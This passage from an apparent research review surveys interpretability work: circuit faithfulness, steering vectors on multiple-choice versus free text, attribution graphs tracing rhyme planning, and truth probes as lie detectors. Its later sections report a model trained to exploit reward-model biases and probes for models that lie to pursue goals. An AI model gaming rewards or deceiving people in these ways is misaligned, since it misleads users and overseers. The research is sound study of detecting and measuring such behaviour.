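The circuit for each separate task barely worked on the other task's prompts, but the mixed circuit did well on both. It was mostly a union of the other two, with only 2% of its connections in neither. A researcher could not have told from its faithfulness score that it contained two mechanisms.

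The team then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They made variants of four tasks, including the name task, by changing things like the number of people or the sentence structure. Across three models, each variant's circuit remained faithful on the other in only 43 of 136 pairs of variants. For the name task, this held for 3 of 21 pairs. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which connections seem to matter for each, then searching for a circuit within each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test, since prompts that look alike in this way may still rely on different mechanisms.

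### Whether a better score means a better circuit

Search methods use a faithfulness score to decide which connections to keep, so a flawed score can lead them to the wrong circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's, then checked on new prompts how often it gave the same answer as the model. Among circuits from four automatic methods, the circuit with the better score gave fewer matching answers in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

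The problem also appeared without any search. The team made edited copies of the published name circuit and scored them under different ablations. The worse copy scored higher in 6.1% of pairs when the team used activations from other prompts, 24.7% when they used averages and 19.5% when they used zeros. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the higher-scoring copy matched the model's answers 15 percentage points less often than the other, on average.

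Geng and colleagues argue that disabling the rest of the model changes the inputs to the parts that remain, so a circuit can score well because it works with those artificial inputs. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the signals from the intact model, which reversed the ranking in 96 of them. They had selected these pairs, so the 96% doesn't apply to misrankings in general.

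Their alternative measure is also limited, because matching the model's answers is still a test of behaviour and the team ran it with part of the model disabled. The circuit that matches more answers may be no closer to the real mechanism. But the results undermine the assumption that a more powerful search for the highest faithfulness will eventually find the mechanism.

### From one token to several

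All of these circuits for the name task concern a single next token. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* observes that almost all work in the field has this restriction. Later methods such as attribution graphs apply to longer texts, but they also start from one chosen token.

To state the paper's next-token and joint-token patching exactly, write P for the probabilities of the intact model and P′ for those of the patched model, given a prompt p. Next-token patching needs an expected text t\*₁ … t\*ₙ, and adds up the effect of the patch at each step along it:

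NextToken(p) = Σᵢ KL( P[tᵢ | p, t\*₁…t\*ᵢ₋₁] ‖ P′[tᵢ | p, t\*₁…t\*ᵢ₋₁] )

Joint-token patching compares the probabilities of all possible sequences:

JointToken(p) = KL( P[t₁…tₙ | p] ‖ P′[t₁…tₙ | p] )

KL is the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For two tokens, the joint version splits into two parts:

JointToken(p) = KL( P[t₁ | p] ‖ P′[t₁ | p] ) + E[ KL( P[t₂ | p, t₁] ‖ P′[t₂ | p, t₁] ) ]

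The average E runs over first tokens t₁ drawn from the intact model. Next-token patching replaces that average with the single expected token.

For example, suppose that after "John gave a drink to" the intact model writes "Mary" or "the" with equal probability. After "the", it writes "bartender" with probability 0.9 and "dog" with probability 0.1. A patch swaps those last two probabilities and changes nothing else. If the expected text begins with "Mary", the next-token measure is zero because it doesn't include predictions made after "the". The divergence after "the" is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76. The model writes "the" half the time, so the joint measure is half of that, about 0.88.

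The joint measure takes a lot of computation because it has to cover every possible continuation. The next-token version can score a whole expected text with one run of each model. For two tokens, an exact joint calculation has to compute each model's predictions after all 50,257 possible first tokens. For three tokens, it has to cover about 2.5 billion possible two-token openings, and a researcher would have to repeat the calculation for every part of the network under test.

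Estimating the joint measure by sampling avoids this problem, but the measure still gives little weight to behaviour that only the patched model shows. Suppose the intact model never writes a threat, but a patch makes it write one 1% of the time and leaves the relative probabilities of all other outputs unchanged. The joint measure is then −ln(0.99), or about 0.01, so a researcher looking for the parts that prevent threats could easily miss the part that was patched.

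The addition experiments in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* use the next-token version, where the expected text is the correct sum. For open-ended answers, the paper proposes using a response the model has written. Researchers run the model on the prompt with blanks in place of the response, then patch activations from that run into a run with the response in place. The parts whose replacement does the most damage are the ones the model needs to reproduce that response. If the model gives a different answer on another try, that answer needs its own analysis because it may depend on other parts.

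## Steering vectors tested on multiple-choice questions and on free text

Researchers can test a steering vector by adding it while a model answers multiple-choice questions and measuring the probabilities of the answer letters. They can also add the same vector while the model writes freely, then grade the text. Comparing the two shows how well the multiple-choice result predicts open-ended behaviour.

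Much of this work uses contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Rimsky and colleagues introduced in 2024. CAA builds a vector from paired answers to the same question. One of its datasets concerns "myopic reward", a preference for a small reward now over a larger one later. A typical question offers a quiz now that pays $1 for a correct answer, or a quiz in a week that pays $2. The researcher runs the model on the question twice, once with "(A)" as the answer and once with "(B)", and saves the activation at the letter in a chosen layer. Over N questions, the vector is

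v = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

where hᵢ⁺ is the activation for the answer that shows the behaviour and hᵢ⁻ the activation for the other answer. Adding αv should increase the behaviour when the strength α is positive and reduce it when α is negative.

Both runs contain the same question, so most of its content cancels in the subtraction. The remaining difference includes both the behaviour and the answer letter. Researchers usually make A the answer that shows the behaviour in half the questions and B in the other half, so that the letters cancel in the average.

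### The meaning or the letter

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested what can happen without that precaution. The team used NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected depending on the context. For example, cooking food on a boat is expected of a chef but taboo for an engineer. Each prompt described a situation, listed the options as A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, and ended with "Answer:". The team saved the activation at that last position and subtracted the activation for one context from the activation for a paired context with a different label.

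Suppose a vector points from "taboo" to "expected", and adding it makes C (expected) more likely relative to A (taboo). The vector could encode the meanings of the options or their letters. To find out which, Gao and colleagues kept the vector, layer and strength fixed and reassigned the letters, for example to A for expected, B for taboo and C for normal. Adding the vector should now make A more likely relative to B if it encodes meaning, but C more likely relative to A if it encodes letters, even though that favours "normal" over "expected". The team calls the second outcome extraction-index following, because the effect stays with the letter's position in the list used to extract the vector.

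The table shows the average change in the log ratio of two letters' probabilities, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length. It covers four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and all three pairs of labels.

| Meaning of A / B / C in the test | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
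| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

A shift of 3.00 multiplies the ratio by about 20. In the second and third rows, where every letter has a new meaning, the ratio shifted away from the intended meaning. In the last three rows, one letter keeps its old meaning, which may explain some of the gains there.

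In these prompts, C was also always the third option listed, so the effect could have come from the row rather than the letter. The team combined the six letterings with six row orders and three sets of symbols (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3), which gave 108 versions of the test. In all four models, the effect depended more on the symbol's place in its set than on the row. But it was much weaker with new symbols. In Mistral, it fell from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with 1/2/3, so much of it depended on the particular letters used to build the vector.

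Gao and colleagues then looked for the part of the vector that was responsible. For many prompts, they computed the gradient of the difference between two letters' logits, the direction in which a small push on the activation changes that difference fastest. Between 4 and 16 directions, depending on the model, captured most of these gradients. The team split the vector into a part v∥ that lies within those directions and a part v⊥ at right angles to them:

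v = v∥ + v⊥,  with  ‖v‖² = ‖v∥‖² + ‖v⊥‖²

On average, v∥ made up 15.4% of the squared norm but kept 96.3% of the letter effect. v⊥, which made up the other 84.6%, kept 1.0% and also had little effect on which meaning the model favored. The full vector moved the probability gap between the original letters by 21.5 percentage points and the gap between the intended labels by 1.8, while v⊥ alone moved them by 0.2 and 0.6. A vector of the same length built directly from the letter gradients had almost twice the full vector's letter effect.

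### Where the meaning won

Over the 108 versions, however, the model Qwen favoured the meaning over the letter, with an average shift of 2.20 against 1.55. Gao and colleagues also tested MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Qwen again favoured the meaning under all five new letterings, while the other three models favoured the letter.

On Social Chemistry 101, where the model judges whether an action is bad, ok or good, the answer's meaning had a larger effect than its letter under every new lettering, averaged over the four models. This may be partly because the team steered three of the four models at earlier layers in that test. On NormBank, the meaning had the larger effect halfway through the network, but the letter did three quarters of the way through.

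The effect also depended on how the team built the vector. When they averaged vectors built under all six letterings, the effect of steering switched to favouring the meaning in Llama and Gemma, and only a small preference for the letter remained in Mistral. The balanced letters in ordinary CAA serve the same purpose. When the team checked Rimsky and colleagues' published hallucination and refusal vectors, swapping A and B left 0.94 to 1.10 times the original effect. The NormBank result is therefore a warning about unbalanced vectors and doesn't show that published vectors merely changed letters.

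Balancing the answer letters doesn't remove every bias. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) built vectors with balanced letters for 40 datasets and found that many still worked better when the desired answer had one particular letter. The favoured letter differed between datasets, so no single correction would fix them all. On several datasets, steering pushed the model away from the desired answer on almost half the questions, which an average over all questions would not show.

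### The same vectors in free text

Gao and colleagues next applied the published vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy to two Llama 2 chat models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, they measured how much the vectors changed the log-probability of the answer showing the behaviour relative to the other answer. For free text, three LLM graders scored each response from 0 to 10, and the team took the median.

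| Behaviour | Change in multiple choice | Change in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | +3.3 | +1.60 |
| Refusal | +3.3 | −0.13 |
| Sycophancy | −0.5 | +1.11 |

The two columns use different scales, and the team used stronger steering in free text, so only the directions of the effects are comparable. A researcher relying on the multiple-choice results would have kept the refusal vector and discarded the sycophancy vector, while the free-text results support the opposite choice. The averages also hide differences between the models. The smaller model accounted for most of the rise in sycophancy, but its hallucination score rose by only 0.29, which is within the noise.

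A preference for one letter can't explain the result for refusal, because the refusal vector still worked after the team swapped A and B. The scores may have had no room to rise. GPT-5.1, one of the graders, gave scores whose average change was exactly zero, with a zero-width confidence interval, which would make sense if the responses were already at one end of the scale. Another possibility is that choosing a ready-made refusal over a ready-made helpful answer is a different task from writing a refusal.

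In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) found a similar split with newer models and a stricter procedure. For each of four models and seven behaviours, Raj used multiple-choice questions to choose the steering layer and strength, with a limit on how much steering could lower the model's scores on three general benchmarks. Raj then kept these settings fixed and tested three of the behaviours on 24 open questions each. An LLM graded the responses from 0 to 4.

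| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Adding the sycophancy vector increased sycophancy and subtracting it reduced sycophancy, as intended. Subtracting the refusal vector reduced refusals, but adding it did not increase them. Adding and subtracting the hallucination vector both raised the hallucination score by about the same amount.

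Raj tested the hallucination vectors on 150 two-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The answers shifted as intended in seven of eight combinations of model and direction, so the vectors worked on unfamiliar questions when the model chose between two answers, but not when it wrote free text. A possible explanation, which Raj did not test directly, is that steering in either direction makes the model less accurate. Across all seven behaviours, the interventions lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by an average of 10 percentage points, although most of the individual drops were within the noise.

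Some steered responses did not finish within the limit of 4,096 tokens. Raj grouped the three responses to each prompt (vector subtracted, no steering, vector added), and 12 of the 288 groups contained an unfinished response. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, seven with the refusal vector subtracted and five with the hallucination vector added. A multiple-choice test can't detect this failure because it stops at the first token. Raj removed these groups before grading, so the scores above leave out some of the worst effects of steering.

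### What carried over to free text

Other comparisons are more encouraging. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) compared four ways of building a steering vector from the same pairs of answers. One was the CAA average. Two used principal components, the directions along which the activations or their differences vary most. The fourth used the weights of a classifier trained to separate the two kinds of answer. CAA ranked first on all seven behaviours in multiple choice and on four of them in free text, where it came second to the classifier on the other three.

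Im and Li also proved that the CAA vector is the best choice by one criterion. It minimises

E ‖h⁺ − h⁻ − v‖²

which is the average squared distance between the steered activation of the undesired answer and the activation of the desired one. This follows from the fact that an average minimises squared error. But the theorem is about activations, not about what the model writes. On survival instinct, the classifier's vector came last in multiple choice and first in free text.

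The sizes of the effects carried over less well than the rankings. In multiple choice, the average probability of the refusing answer was 88% with the CAA vector added and 23% with it subtracted. In free text, the gap between adding and subtracting was only 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. Part of this difference may arise because Im and Li tuned the steering strength for multiple choice but kept it fixed for free text. They also built separate vectors for free text, from questions followed by full written answers. Their results therefore show that a method that works well in one format tends to work well in the other, but a single vector could still behave differently in the two.

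Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, also built vectors from written answers. They told a model to show a behaviour in one response and its opposite in another, then averaged the activations over each whole response. Vectors built this way often worked well. In Gemma, the hallucination score rose from 0.28 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, but in Qwen the vector for survival instinct had almost no effect at any layer.

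The team's main aim was to find a good layer without testing them all. They placed each training activation on the line along which the steering vector points and measured how well the two kinds of answer separated:

d′ = |mean(P⁺) − mean(P⁻)| / √(½(var(P⁺) + var(P⁻)))

P⁺ and P⁻ are the positions of the activations for answers with and without the behaviour. A high d′ means the two groups are far apart compared with the spread within each. Trying only the three layers with the highest d′ recovered a median of 97% of the best possible improvement in multiple choice and 100% in free text. When the team built the free-text vectors from only the last token of each response, the free-text median was 90%.

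Predicting individual outputs was much less successful. Hundia and colleagues tested whether an answer's position on the line could be used, like a probe, to tell whether steering had worked on that answer. In multiple choice, the correlation was between 0.92 and 1.00 for three of the five behaviours and close to zero for the other two. In free text, it varied widely between behaviours, models and ways of building the vector. So the choice of layer, which depends on averages over many examples, carried over to free text better than predictions about individual responses.

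### The first token and the written answer

Even without steering, the letter probabilities can indicate a different answer from the one a model writes. Researchers commonly treat the option letter with the highest first-token probability as the model's answer. But a chat model may begin with "Sure" or refuse to answer. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the first-token choice with the written answer on 414 opinion questions. In Llama 2, they differed on 66.2% of questions for the smallest model and 13.3% for the largest.

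Refusals caused many of these mismatches, and the prompt format caused others. When the instructions included a sample question with the answer "C", the largest Llama 2 model gave C the highest probability about 85% of the time, while its written answers were more evenly spread. These models are old, and the problem was already smaller in the larger ones. Still, the mismatches show that a steering vector could change the relative probabilities of two answer letters without changing what the model would write.

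One remedy was to let the model write its answer and train a classifier to identify which option it had chosen. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, shuffled the options and found that answers read this way were more stable than answers read from the first token. For the smallest Llama 2 model, the entropy of its answers across shuffles (lower is more consistent) was 1.04 by first token and 0.68 by written answer. For a Mistral model, both figures were 0.52. That model usually began with the letter of its written answer, so the two methods gave different answers less often.

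Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) later showed, in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, that the options alone can reveal the answer. They trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question, and it was correct 83% of the time on a two-option version of TruthfulQA. In their alternative, answer matching, a model answers the question without seeing any options, and a second model compares the response with a reference answer.

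They tested this on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the program and 0 is chance, answer matching scored 0.97 even with a grader of only 1.7 billion parameters. Multiple choice scored 0.26, mostly because models picked the right option for problems they couldn't solve without seeing the options. A much larger grader scored 0.72 without the reference answer and 0.98 with it.

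The reference answer gives graders something fixed to compare an output against, much as a list of labels does in a classifier. Sycophancy and refusal have no reference answer, so graders in steering studies apply a written description of the behaviour. The near-perfect scores for answer matching don't apply to this kind of grading.

### How far to trust the graders

Gao and colleagues compared their graders' scores with human scores on 180 of the 918 free-text responses. Two annotators scored the responses without knowing which model had written them or how it had been steered, and one of the researchers settled the largest disagreements under the same conditions. The graders' median score correlated with the final human score (r = 0.927) about as strongly as the two annotators' scores correlated with each other (r = 0.930).

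This agreement supports the graders' scores for single responses, but steering studies depend on differences between scores. Gao and colleagues compared graders' and people's estimates of the average effect of steering in 12 combinations of model, behaviour and strength, and the two agreed on the direction of the effect in 10. Agreement on individual scores was also weaker for refusal (a correlation of 0.881) than for hallucination (0.962). Small effects, such as the −0.13 for refusal, are therefore the least certain. Raj used a single grader with no human check, which is a reason for caution about a rise in hallucination from 1.86 to 2.08.

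Hundia and colleagues note that strong steering often produces nonsense, which a grader may score as hallucination. Steering that only breaks the model can then look successful. To guard against this, they had the grader score fluency separately and rejected any combination of layer and strength unless more than 28 of 32 responses were acceptably fluent. Raj removed responses that never ended but did not report a separate fluency score. Some of the rise in hallucination could therefore come from damaged text, although the limits on benchmark losses make severe damage less likely.

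A scale from 0 ("no survival instinct") to 10 ("strong survival instinct") may also give the same score to a response that ignores the subject and one that welcomes being shut down. For behaviours with a clear opposite, Hundia and colleagues used a scale from −5 to 5, with neutral responses at 0.

A scoring rule can also miss behaviour that its designers did not anticipate. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) studied whether models use the right pronouns for people. One test compared the probabilities of different pronouns in a fixed sentence, and another checked the first pronoun the model wrote when it continued the text. The results differed in 20.2% of cases. People who read 2,400 of the continuations also found models avoiding pronouns altogether, commenting on someone's pronouns, or adding other gendered words, none of which can be detected by checking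 the first pronoun.

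## Planning a rhyme: tracing one word of a longer text

Researchers can let a model write freely and then explain a single token of what it wrote, instead of grading the whole text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a method for this in two companion papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to build an attribution graph, a diagram of how internal features contribute to one chosen output token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. In one of its examples, the model seems to choose the last word of a line of verse before it starts writing the line.

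### Building the graph

A diagram of neurons would be hard to read because, as in InceptionV1, many of them have mixed roles. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers using features. Only a small fraction of the features are active at any position, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as a word or a rhyme sound. At layer ℓ the transcoder computes

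aℓ = JumpReLU(Eℓ xℓ)

ŷℓ = D₁,ℓ a₁ + D₂,ℓ a₂ + … + Dℓ,ℓ aℓ

Here xℓ is the model's activation at that layer, aℓ lists how active each feature is, and ŷℓ estimates the MLP's output. E and D are learned weights, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training penalises both errors in ŷℓ and the amount of feature activity. The version for Haiku has 30 million features.

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". In tests on a smaller, 18-layer model, the best replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The tests excluded tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence.

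The replacement model disagrees with the original half the time, so the team corrects it separately for each prompt. They add error terms, which make up the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's estimate. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each head attends to each position) and the scaling factors that normalise activations at their values from the original run. The corrected model matches the original's output exactly on that prompt, but the corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way. The error terms also have no interpretation, so the graph explains little where they are large.

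With these parts frozen, the contributions to a feature simply add up. If feature s has activation aₛ and is connected to feature t with weight wₛₜ, then

input to t = Σₛ aₛ wₛₜ

where the sum also includes the error terms and the prompt's own tokens. Each term is one arrow in the graph. The researcher starts at the logit of the chosen token and follows the arrows back to the prompt. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the team prunes the graph, which removes about nine tenths of the nodes and about 20% of the behaviour explained. Someone then has to label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. The finished graph is a hypothesis, and the team tests it by changing those features in the original model.

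### The rabbit couplet

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and asked for a rhyming couplet. Taking the most likely token at each step, the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The team expected to find that the model improvised, writing most of the line without regard to the rhyme and then choosing a word that fit.

The graph traced back from "rabbit" suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. Important features were active at the newline token between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then contributed to the choice of the last word.

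The team tested this by suppressing or adding features at the newline. In one set of experiments they kept the words "His hunger was like a starving" and measured how the line ended. In another they let the model write the whole line and estimated the probability of each final word from 500 samples.

| Change at the newline | Ending after "like a starving" | Final word when the model writes the whole line |
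|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress both, add "green" | phrases ending in "green", at least 41% | green 73% |

Suppressing "rabbit" almost eliminated that ending in both settings, which is good evidence that the features matter. With the start of the line fixed, "habit" replaced "rabbit" almost every time, but when the model wrote the whole line, "habit" became less common and "it" became the main ending. Fixing most of the text can therefore make an intervention's effect look more predictable than it is.

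The features also affected the words leading up to the rhyme. A second graph, traced from "like", showed the "rabbit" features promoting features for comparisons. When the team suppressed "rabbit" after "His hunger was", the model continued with "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". The team could change the final word by suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding "green", but only when they did it at the newline.

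To test this more widely, they added the "rabbit" or "green" feature in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. This shows that the model can write towards a word it is given, but not how often it plans one on its own. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. Anthropic later found a planned rhyme in a newer Claude model using natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text.

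### Looking for the same plan in open models

Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Haiku because Anthropic hasn't released the model's weights. But Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for several open models, and other researchers have used simpler tools to look for planning.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used steering vectors on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They built each vector from first lines with two different rhymes and added it at a single token. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all the models. Without steering, Gemma2 9B, one of Google's open models, continued a couplet with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

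To check whether the earlier words had been leading up to the rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. The model produced the new rhyme from steered lines about as often as it produced the original rhyme from ordinary lines. They concluded that even the smallest models plan.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) is more sceptical. It distinguishes forward planning, where a representation causes the model to produce a later word, from backward planning, where the representation also causes the model to write a context that suits that word. Using attribution graphs on five Qwen-3 models, Hanna and Ameisen found clear planning over very short distances. The 14-billion-parameter model completed "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" because features for "accountant"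 were already active. Deleting these features made the model worse at choosing "an". The smallest models always chose "a".

On couplets, the larger Qwen models mostly began the second line without much planning. Near the end of that line, they attended back to the end of the first line and picked up the rhyme sound. When Hanna and Ameisen steered the rhyme features there toward a new rhyme, the 14-billion-parameter model produced it about 40% of the time. Without steering, it produced the original rhyme about 60% of the time. This is forward planning, but they found little evidence of backward planning, because with the steering left on, the model was no more likely to reach the new rhyme from the line it had written under steering than from the original line.

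The disagreement with Maar and colleagues may come partly from the tests. A phrase such as "bathed in a golden" is enough to suggest "light" without the first line, even if the model began preparing for the rhyme only a few words earlier. Hanna and Ameisen did find features in the larger models that prepared short phrases such as "in the night".

The newline's role in Haiku was also unusual. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, patched in the newline's activation from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma3 27B, up to 63% of the new lines took the other couplet's rhyme (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%, from only five pairs of prompts). Five attention heads accounted for about 90% of this effect. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the newline had almost no effect,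 even though a probe could predict the coming rhyme from it. Those models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line instead, so a researcher relying on the probe would have mislocated the plan.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) found no sign of a plan at the newline in four models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. In one test on Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin added a feature for "around" at the newline and suppressed the features for the expected rhyme. "Around" became the first word in 703 of 720 lines, but the rhyme usually did not change, as in "Around the beach he soon found out."

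The scoring rule nearly hid this because it counted lines that ended with the word "around" itself. Without those lines, the number ending in the new rhyme rose from 17 to 23, a difference that chance could easily produce. With them, it rose from 21 to 38, which looks like a modest success.

Jacopin's search for features that promote rhyming words might have missed a plan stored in another form. A further test avoided features by patching in the newline's entire activation from a poem with a different rhyme. Only 11 of 1,260 lines took the new rhyme, compared with 4 without patching. Jacopin treats these results as a limit on how far the Haiku finding generalises, not as a refutation. They also fit the other studies, since a small model can carry the rhyme at the last word of the first line without having a plan at the newline.

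### Why a paragraph is harder

The rabbit experiment is evidence about open-ended writing, because nobody gave Haiku a list of possible endings and changing a few features altered whole lines it then wrote. But a rhyme makes the problem much easier, because it limits the plausible endings and the researcher knows which word to study and how to check it.

Ordinary prose rarely has a word that can be predicted as far ahead as a rhyme. For comparison, Ma and Rui trained probes to predict upcoming tokens in general text. Eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies. Probes did far better on the couplets, where the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the newline on average.

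An attribution graph also explains a token only given the text before it. The graph for "rabbit" takes "His hunger was like a starving" as given, so it can't explain why the model wrote that line instead of another. A 200-token paragraph would need 200 graphs. Lindsey and colleagues report that one graph can take a researcher more than an hour to understand, so the paragraph could take 200 hours, and there is no established way to combine the graphs into one explanation. They name reasoning with no single decisive token as a case where the method fails, and they had not applied it to prompts longer than about a hundred tokens. They estimate that it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their findings as claims about particular examples.

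Researchers can sometimes study a longer behaviour by tracing one token. Claude usually begins a refusal with "I apologize", so the team traced refusals from the word "I". They also studied a model trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. Asked about law schools, it listed some and then abruptly urged the user to call 9-1-1 if they witnessed a crime. In a graph for the first word of this digression, the team found features for the reward models' biases. When they suppressed these features, the share of continuations mentioning 9-1-1 fell from 42% to 6%, and the share encouraging people to vote fell from 56% to zero, in samples of 50. The team had found the features by tracing one token, but they still had to sample longer continuations to measure the features' effects.

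Later work fills in part of what the frozen attention patterns leave out. In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the original graph showed only that Haiku answered "B" because it had attended to option B. It didn't show how the model knew that B was right. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features:

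score = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢᵀ W kⱼ

where the qᵢ are features at the position that is attending, the kⱼ are features at the position it might attend to, and W is the head's weight matrix. (The full sum also includes bias and error terms.) This revealed "correct answer" features on the right option, which drew the attention of certain heads. The improvement has a cost, because the new graphs use sparse autoencoders in place of transcoders, and the steps through the MLPs no longer add up linearly. The method also doesn't automatically show why a head ignored the other positions.

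Grouping tokens could reduce the number of separate explanations. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) criticise circuit searches for assuming that a circuit is the same at every token position. They group tokens into spans that play the same role in different prompts. These spans help to compare prompts, but a freely written paragraph would still need more than one explanation.

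Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting the graph from something broader than a token, such as a direction in the model's activations that represents refusing or making a particular suggestion. Researchers would first have to find that direction, for example with a probe or by averaging activations as for a steering vector, and show that it causes the behaviour. The graph could then cover a behaviour that no single word expresses, but its quality would be limited by how well the direction represents that behaviour.

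## Truth and deception probes moved from single statements to agents

Researchers have looked for honesty in a model's activations because no single word shows whether the model is being honest. They started with a closed-label task, in which a probe classifies short statements as true or false. A probe that also worked on anything a model wrote would be a lie detector, and researchers have since tried probes on conversations and agents.

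### Near-perfect scores on short statements

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a standard design. They run a model on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." and save the activation h at the final full stop, in one layer. The probe then computes

p(true) = σ( w · (h − μ) )

where μ is the average activation over the training sentences and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number into a probability. Training adjusts the vector w until p is high for the true sentences and low for the false ones. Researchers call w a truth direction. The simplest training set has 1,116 labelled sentences about cities, with another 478 held back for testing.

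Most studies report a probe's success as its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. If two true statements score 0.9 and 0.6, and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score false statements higher than true ones.

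Truth probes score almost perfectly on statements like those they were trained on. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B, using statements about animals. All four reached an AUROC of 1.0 on new statements from the same set. When the team gave the model random weights, the AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes were detecting something the model had learned in training.

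Small changes in wording could still make probes fail. In layers 4 to 10 of the chat version of that model, Poulis and colleagues' city probe had an AUROC near 0 on negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." It almost always ranked true sentences below false ones, as if the word "not" were missing. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Bao and colleagues found that it also depended on the model. Probes trained on positive statements failed on negated ones for all six topics in Llama 2 7B, but beat chance on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

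Researchers wrote all of these statements or took them from existing datasets. The scores therefore show how a model represents text it reads, which may differ from how it represents its own lies.

### Lies in the middle of a conversation

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, turned 5,202 true and false statements into scripted conversations in which an assistant either told the truth or lied. They tested two 8-billion-parameter models. Probes trained on the plain statements transferred well to short conversations that ended with the lie, but their accuracy (the study doesn't report AUROC) was very poor when small talk followed the lie. Training on one of the short conversation formats didn't solve the problem.

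These probes read only the last token of the conversation. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens suspected that small talk weakened the connection between that token and the lie, so they added a fixed closing phrase asking the model to consider whether the conversation contained lies. The probes then transferred much better to the longer conversations. A control phrase about counting letters also helped, though less, so part of the gain came from making every conversation end the same way.

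The remedy works by putting a closed question at the end of an open conversation. The researchers centred the activations separately for each format and topic, which requires a collection of similar conversations. Checking a single new conversation would need another way to centre the activations.

### Lies of a different kind

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe in Llama-3.3-70B for each of five kinds of truth: definitional, factual, logical and ethical truth, and truth within a work of fiction. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of statement and transferred well to the other four. Each also transferred to some earlier tests in which models lied in pursuit of a goal.

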